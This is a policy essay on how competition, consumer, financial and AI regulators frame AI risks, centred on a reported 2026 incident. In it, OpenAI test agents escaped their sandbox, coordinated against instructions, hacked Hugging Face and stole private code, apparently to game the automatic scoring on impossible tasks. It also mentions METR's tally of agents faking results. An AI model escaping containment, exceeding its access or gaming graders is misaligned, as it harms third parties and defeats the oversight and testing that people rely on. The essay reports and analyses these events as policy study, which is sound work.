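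The Commission showed little interest in a voluntary pact. Ekonomist's *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor* reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier answered questions about the slowdown by pointing to the AI Act. He said companies have to prove that their services are safe to use, and that compliance is a legal duty. He also said he did not know of any approach from Anthropic. This answers Amodei only in part, since the Act regulates the risks of advanced models but does not limit how fast the industry develops them.

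In the UK, the CMA does not seem to have taken a public position on the slowdown. Its closest precedent is its 2023 guidance, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate against climate change. Normally the benefits of an agreement have to compensate customers in the affected market. For climate agreements, the CMA is willing to count the benefits to all UK consumers. A similar approach to AI safety would help Amodei's case, but the guidance covers only the environment.

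### The car makers and the long-run argument

The best-known European case about slowing a technology down involved diesel cars. In July 2021, when Vestager was in charge of competition policy, the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for a cartel with Daimler, which avoided a fine because it had reported the cartel. Their cars sprayed a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust to break down harmful nitrogen oxides. Using more AdBlue cleans the exhaust better but requires a larger tank or more frequent refills. Between 2009 and 2014, the companies coordinated tank sizes and the distance a car could travel between refills, so they avoided competing to clean the exhaust better than the law required.

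The Commission punished the car makers for limiting technical development, although they had not fixed prices or divided up customers. It might describe an AI slowdown the same way. But the car makers agreed to be less careful than they could have been, whereas Amodei wants companies to be more careful. The case is a closer precedent against an agreement among AI developers not to test their models more thoroughly than the law requires. A common safety test could turn into such an agreement if companies came to treat it as a maximum.

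The Commission also told the car makers which parts of their cooperation were acceptable, such as agreeing on a standard shape for the opening of the AdBlue tank. A common format for reporting AI incidents would probably be acceptable for the same reason, since companies could still compete on everything else.

Unlike the car makers, defenders of a slowdown can argue that an agreement could increase output in the long run by preventing a catastrophe that would end or cripple the AI industry. Competition law usually aims for more output. Suppose the industry would produce $100 billion of value a year for 30 years. A one-year pause would cost $100 billion and protect the remaining $2.9 trillion from a catastrophe that stops all later production. It would increase expected output only if it lowered the chance of that catastrophe by more than about 3.4 percentage points (100 divided by 2,900).

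That condition is hard to meet, and no court could confidently measure such a small change in risk. The calculation also counts a catastrophe only as lost sales of AI. If it counted deaths, a much smaller reduction in risk would justify the pause, but American judges would then have to weigh lives against competition, which the engineers' case largely prevents.

European law might be more accommodating, because it lets companies defend a restrictive agreement by pointing to its benefits, if consumers get a fair share of them. Preventing an epidemic would benefit chatbot customers along with everyone else. But the companies would also have to show that the agreement was indispensable and that enough competition remained. A pact among all the leading developers might not leave enough competition, and one that excluded some of them would do less to stop the race.

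## How the description of a risk changes what regulators do

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Consumer protection officials, competition authorities, bank supervisors, the European AI Office and criminal prosecutors all had possible reasons for concern about the attack. It is therefore a good case for asking whether the way officials describe a risk changes what they do, or whether their legal powers and their governments' politics determine what they do and they choose a description to match.

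### The attack on Hugging Face

According to its technical report, OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit security flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and relied on an isolated test environment to keep the agents off the internet. On 8 July, agents began to escape that environment. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's live systems, gained administrator-level control of part of them and copied four private collections of code. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release.

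Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could get a passing score on tasks they could not solve.

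OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended. It told Hugging Face the next day and the public the day after that. It had missed several chances to find out sooner. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff traced it to a cyber test but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal software service. They shut the service down, made repairs and resumed cyber testing on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again a day later. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

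### Five descriptions of one attack

The middle columns of this table are an interpretation based on the powers of each kind of authority. The last column lists what the authorities had publicly done by early December 2026.

| Authority | Problem | Cause | Victim | Remedy | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | Carelessness, or false claims about safety | Poor precautions during tests | Consumers | Liability, and orders about future conduct | The FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic |
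| Competition | Dependence on one platform and a few developers | Concentrated control of AI | Rival developers and Hugging Face's users | Fair access, or a blocked merger | No known case over the attack; the US Justice Department is examining Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face for other reasons |
| Financial stability | A preview of attacks on many banks at once | Shared software, with flaws that AI finds faster than firms repair them | Banks and depositors | Faster repairs, and early access to new models for defenders | The FSB's chair warned the G20 about frontier AI and cyber risk in general |
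| AI regulation | Loss of control, and cyber offence | A very capable model and weak containment | The public and the EU market | Better testing and security, or limits on the model | The AI Office sent formal requests for information |
| Criminal law | Unauthorised access to computers | Somebody's intent, if anyone had it | Hugging Face | Prosecution | No known charges; general guidance on companies' use of AI |

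The EU's rules on unfair decisions about individuals hardly apply to this attack, because the agents did not refuse anyone a loan or a job. But they did use real people's login credentials, so a data protection authority could probably also have described the attack as a data protection matter.

The FTC and the AI Office both used formal powers but asked for different things. The FTC's subpoenas cover marketing materials, while the AI Office's safety requests concern subjects such as independent evaluation. The News International reports that it is looking at whether the companies took reasonable precautions to protect users from unpredictable behaviour. Each agency asked for the evidence it would need under its own law. A misleading advertisement could win a case for the FTC but would be much less useful to the AI Office.

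The timing of the European requests also suggests that regulators' legal powers influenced their actions more than their descriptions of the risk did. On 31 July, two days before the AI Office could enforce the rules for advanced models, Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before making them public. The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes one official as saying they would see whether to follow up "more formally". The Office sent its first formal requests before the end of August, although officials' description of the danger had changed very little. According to Mondaq, such a request has to state its legal basis, set a deadline and warn of fines for misleading answers.

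Descriptions matter more when it is unclear whether a law applies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the AI Act reaches in these cases. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, citing Euronews, reports that a Commission official argued the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. Even when nobody disputes the facts, the Office may have a strong case if the attack is described as a model doing damage in the EU market, but no case if it is described as a test that went wrong.

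A description can also lead officials to intervene at the wrong time. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for technology, said that companies' warnings about human extinction might be partly marketing, but that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, she also worried that competitive pressure would lead companies to release products they had not tested enough. That is a sensible description of an unsafe product, and the natural remedy is more testing before release.

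But the prototype behind most of the attack was not going on the market, and it did its damage during a test. Someone who saw the attack as a dangerous experiment, like work on a virus in a laboratory, would probably worry first about where the experiment takes place. They might require a secure facility, an inspection before the experiment starts and a rule that staff stop it when an alarm goes off. Both descriptions fit what Virkkunen knows about AI, but an agency would spend its time quite differently depending on which one it used.

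### A warning about the system and a rule about conflicts

Gary Gensler's time at the SEC is a better test, because the rule he proposed addressed a different danger from the one he described. In July 2023 he gave his speech about shared models and monocultures. Nine days later, the SEC proposed rules for brokers and investment advisers that use predictive data analytics, including AI, in their dealings with investors. The rules were meant to stop firms from using the technology to influence investors for the firms' benefit and at investors' expense, according to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025).

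Suppose a broker earns $1 per trade, and its app learns that a notification at 9 a.m. raises the average customer's trades from two to five a month. With a million customers, the broker makes an extra $3 million a month, whether or not the customers gain anything. Under the proposal, the broker would have had to eliminate this conflict of interest or neutralise its effect.

Suppose a thousand advisers use the same base model to give advice in each client's interest, and one morning its output leads them all to recommend selling. No firm has put its own interests first, so there is no conflict of interest to eliminate, and the SEC's proposal would have done nothing about the resulting crash. Yet this crash is much closer to the crisis that Gensler called nearly unavoidable, so adopting the full proposal would not have made that crisis much less likely.

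His legal powers probably explain most of the difference. The SEC proposed the rules under the two main laws that let it regulate brokers and advisers. Under those laws, an official who wants to protect investors can easily find a conflict of interest to regulate. A limit on how many firms may use one model would have been much harder to justify, and it is hard to say what the limit would be. His proposal dealt with one firm at a time, like the rules he had criticised.

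The SEC formally withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025 and would have to issue a new one to pursue the rule again (*Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics*, 2025). There are two explanations for the withdrawal, and both are probably partly right.

One explanation is that the rule was bad, or at least unpopular. According to freewritings.law (2025), it "proved extremely controversial". The Insured Retirement Institute, an industry group, objected to what 401k Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration* called its "broad and prescriptive compliance burdens". A broad definition of the technology can create such burdens, because a firm may have to look for conflicts in a simple spreadsheet as well as in a trading app. Gensler did not finish the rule in the year and a half or so between its proposal and his departure.

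The other explanation is the change of president. Proskauer's *SEC Withdraws Fourteen Rule Proposals* (2025) points out that the SEC withdrew 14 of the previous administration's proposals at once, and that most observers had already doubted the new commissioners would adopt them. The proposals covered matters as different as shareholder votes and the safekeeping of clients' assets. If objections to AI rules had been the main reason, the SEC would not have needed to withdraw the other 13 on the same day.

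The controversy helps explain why Gensler failed to adopt the rule, and politics explains why his successors formally abandoned it. Neither explanation is much evidence about his systemic warning, because the SEC never proposed a rule about shared models that critics could have opposed.

### Instruments aimed at the whole system

British and European authorities have gone further in regulating what financial firms share, but mostly for one kind of failure.

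| Instrument | What it addresses | Is it binding? | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK regime for critical third parties | Breakdowns at suppliers that many financial firms share | Yes, for suppliers the Treasury names | Nine suppliers named |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Technology failures at financial firms and their suppliers | Yes, though suppliers mostly receive recommendations | 19 suppliers named by July |
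| AI stress tests in the UK | Firms that act alike, and market shocks | No | The Bank of England is running simulations |
| FSB's sound practices | Each firm's own use of AI | No | Draft published in June |
| Separate rules for autonomous AI | Systems that act without a person's approval | No | A suggestion |

The first of these comes closest to answering Gensler's complaint. Under a 2023 law, the UK Treasury can name a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (its banking supervisor) and the Financial Conduct Authority then oversee the supplier jointly. Supervisors no longer have to examine Amazon's cloud through the contracts of each bank that rents it. Sarah Breeden of the Bank said such suppliers "can introduce new forms of systemic risk", according to the Bank of England's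 *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026).

The regulators' rules took effect in January 2025 but applied to no supplier until 13 July 2026, when the first four designations started. These covered Oracle and the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reports that five more followed in November. A designated supplier must test its resilience, assess itself regularly and report major incidents, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience* (2026).

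These powers let financial regulators directly oversee companies they could previously reach only through their customers. But National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026) stresses that the oversight covers only the important services a supplier provides to finance. The rules also aim to keep those services running. Suppose 20 banks use a cloud company's AI model for lending, and the model underestimates the risk of restaurant loans. The company may have met its duties in full if the service is always available and recovers from every test attack, even though all 20 banks make the same bad loans.

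DORA has a similar purpose and a similar limit. It makes financial firms manage their technology risks, test their systems and report serious incidents. European supervisors also oversee critical suppliers, and can inspect them and fine those that refuse to cooperate. But their main tool is a recommendation. If a supplier ignores it, national authorities can eventually make banks stop using the service, a severe threat but not a very believable one when a bank has no other supplier to use. British regulators can make rules for a supplier directly and enforce them.

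In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate critical AI providers as well as cloud companies. Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026) reports that the committee welcomed the first four designations but said the government might still need to add specific AI firms. The committee also called for AI-specific stress tests, and Breeden responded by citing the Bank's simulations of herding.

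That answer only partly addresses the committee's concern. Simulations could show supervisors that a hundred funds would sell at the same moment, which resilience rules would not reveal. But a simulation of herding changes nothing for any firm unless supervisors follow it with a rule, whereas the Bank can require a bank to raise more capital if it does badly in an ordinary stress test. It is also not obvious which firm supervisors should blame for herding if each one was behaving sensibly.

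The Financial Stability Board (FSB) takes a softer approach still. In June 2026 it proposed 12 "sound practices" and strongly encouraged the boards and senior managers of financial firms to refer to them. They include advice on controlling AI agents, according to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). The final version was due in October. The practices are not an international standard, and firms do not have to follow them. However, Linklaters suggests in *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* (2026) that supervisors may come to use them to judge whether a firm has met its existing duties.

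In its consultation, the Financial Stability Board (2026) asked whether the practices were flexible enough for newer types of AI. The deadline for answers was 22 July, one day after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so most respondents presumably answered without knowing that hundreds of agents could organise an attack together. The practices also address one firm at a time. They may help a bank control its own agents, but Gensler warned that a hundred well-managed banks could still fail together.

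Breeden has suggested that autonomous AI may need its own rules. The argument for them is that much of financial regulation assumes a responsible person made or approved each decision, and that assumption weakens when an agent makes thousands of trades before anyone looks. No such rules have followed yet. In finance, the binding measures mostly deal with outages, while the measures that deal with firms acting alike are not binding. Supervisors have described both dangers for years, but they are treated differently, seemingly because lawyers can fairly easily write an enforceable duty to recover from an outage, and a duty not to resemble one's competitors would be very strange.

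### Politics as a rival explanation

Governments can change what an agency does without changing its legal powers or the facts. The British government has pressed its regulators to support economic growth. In January 2025 ministers replaced the chair of the CMA with a former head of Amazon's British business. That May they sent the CMA a new "strategic steer", a statement of priorities that asked it to put growth and investment first. The CMA should take the steer into account but does not have to obey it.

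The evidence is mixed on whether the government's growth steer made the CMA more lenient towards AI companies. The CMA ended its review of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in March 2025, only weeks after its change of chair. The timing looks suspicious, but the CMA had already let Microsoft's deal with Mistral and Amazon's with Anthropic go ahead in 2024, so it was hardly changing course. The steer may have made the CMA quicker to close doubtful cases, but it did not stop the CMA from using a strong power against a very large company when it issued its June 2026 order to Google about publishers' content.

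Politics can favour one description of a risk over another, as the case of the cloud companies shows. In March 2026 the CMA was considering whether to use its digital markets powers on Microsoft and Amazon, which could help customers switch. That approach treats customers' dependence as the problem. The Treasury has designated the same two groups as critical third parties, which leaves the dependence in place and tries to make it safer. The first four suppliers to be designated all publicly welcomed it, and the minister responsible said it would protect consumers and businesses "while supporting growth across the economy", according to Business News Wales' *UK Financial System Strengthened With New Safeguards for Major Technology Providers* (2026). A government that wants both investment and stability has good reason to prefer a description that lets large suppliers keep their customers.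 If banks come to see a designated supplier as officially safe, they may depend on it more.

American politics explains the end of the SEC's proposal quite well, but it explains the FTC's actions less well. The FTC subpoenaed two of the country's leading AI developers, even though Andrew Ferguson works for an administration that wants to win the AI race. Engadget notes that he also belongs to the administration's new AI task force, which seems mainly meant to promote American industry.

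Voters may be part of the reason. CBS News cites a poll in which 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. An investigation of consumer harm lets the administration respond to these voters without asking Congress for new rules. Lina Khan had used the same agency and the same statute mostly to ask who controlled the technology. On this reading, the description of the risk still shaped what the agency did, but politics determined which description it used.

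Showing that a description has an effect of its own would take an unusual case, in which the description changed but the law, the government and the facts did not. The closest example is the EU's code of practice, whose drafters relied on the word "specific" in the AI Act when they took discrimination off the main list of risks. The Act had not changed, and biased models had not become less common, but companies that follow the code now have to do much less about discrimination than the earlier draft required.

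That example and the dispute over OpenAI's test both depend on an unclear legal term. When a law is clear, describing the danger differently achieves little. The FSB, for example, could not break up an AI monopoly even if it called the monopoly a grave threat to finance.

### What falls between the authorities

Some dangers fit several descriptions of risk, but no regulator is responsible for them. One example is a model that gives 20 banks the same wrong answer. A banking supervisor sees an acceptable risk at each bank, the rules for critical suppliers cover whether the service works, and a competition authority needs some abuse of market power before it can act. The AI Office could act only if the error came specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models. Somebody at the Bank of England might notice the problem in a simulation, but would then have to persuade a colleague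 with different powers to act.

There is a larger gap in the oversight of what happens inside an AI company before anyone outside gets hurt. The prototype in OpenAI's test was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Because it was for internal use, the AI Act may not have covered it until it escaped. The British rules for critical suppliers would not have helped either. Even if the Treasury had designated OpenAI, regulators could have overseen only its services to financial firms, not an experiment in its own laboratory.

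Reporting rules might close part of the gap, depending on how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026) argues that the attack on Hugging Face was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI, for example, sent no formal report about a later security incident known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) notes that the Act is not entirely clear about the seriousness threshold for reporting.

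No authority routinely investigates why such incidents happen. When an airliner crashes in the United States, a public body whose only job is to find the cause leads the investigation, and a different agency regulates the airline. In this case, OpenAI gave three outside researchers access to study the agents' behaviour, and it could remove any non-public information from what they published. They say they took no payment and that, except where they noted it, the removals left out nothing important to their conclusions. They could explain in detail why 700 agents joined in, but their scope excluded the earlier incidents during training and OpenAI's own handling of the attack, including why the staff on call had let the test continue in June.

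According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. METR now wants companies to track such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones, with the ability to run the models involved and study their training data. The FTC and the AI Office may eventually obtain some of this material, but the FTC will be looking for injured consumers and the AI Office for breaches of the Act.

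By late May, OpenAI's agents had reached the internet without permission, and one of the company's internal teams had seen some of this activity. By early July, the agents had taken over an internal service. Nobody outside the company had suffered any known harm, so there was no consumer to compensate, no excluded rival, no bank whose service was disrupted, and probably no incident that the law clearly required OpenAI to report. OpenAI did not need any official's permission to restart the tests on 7 July.
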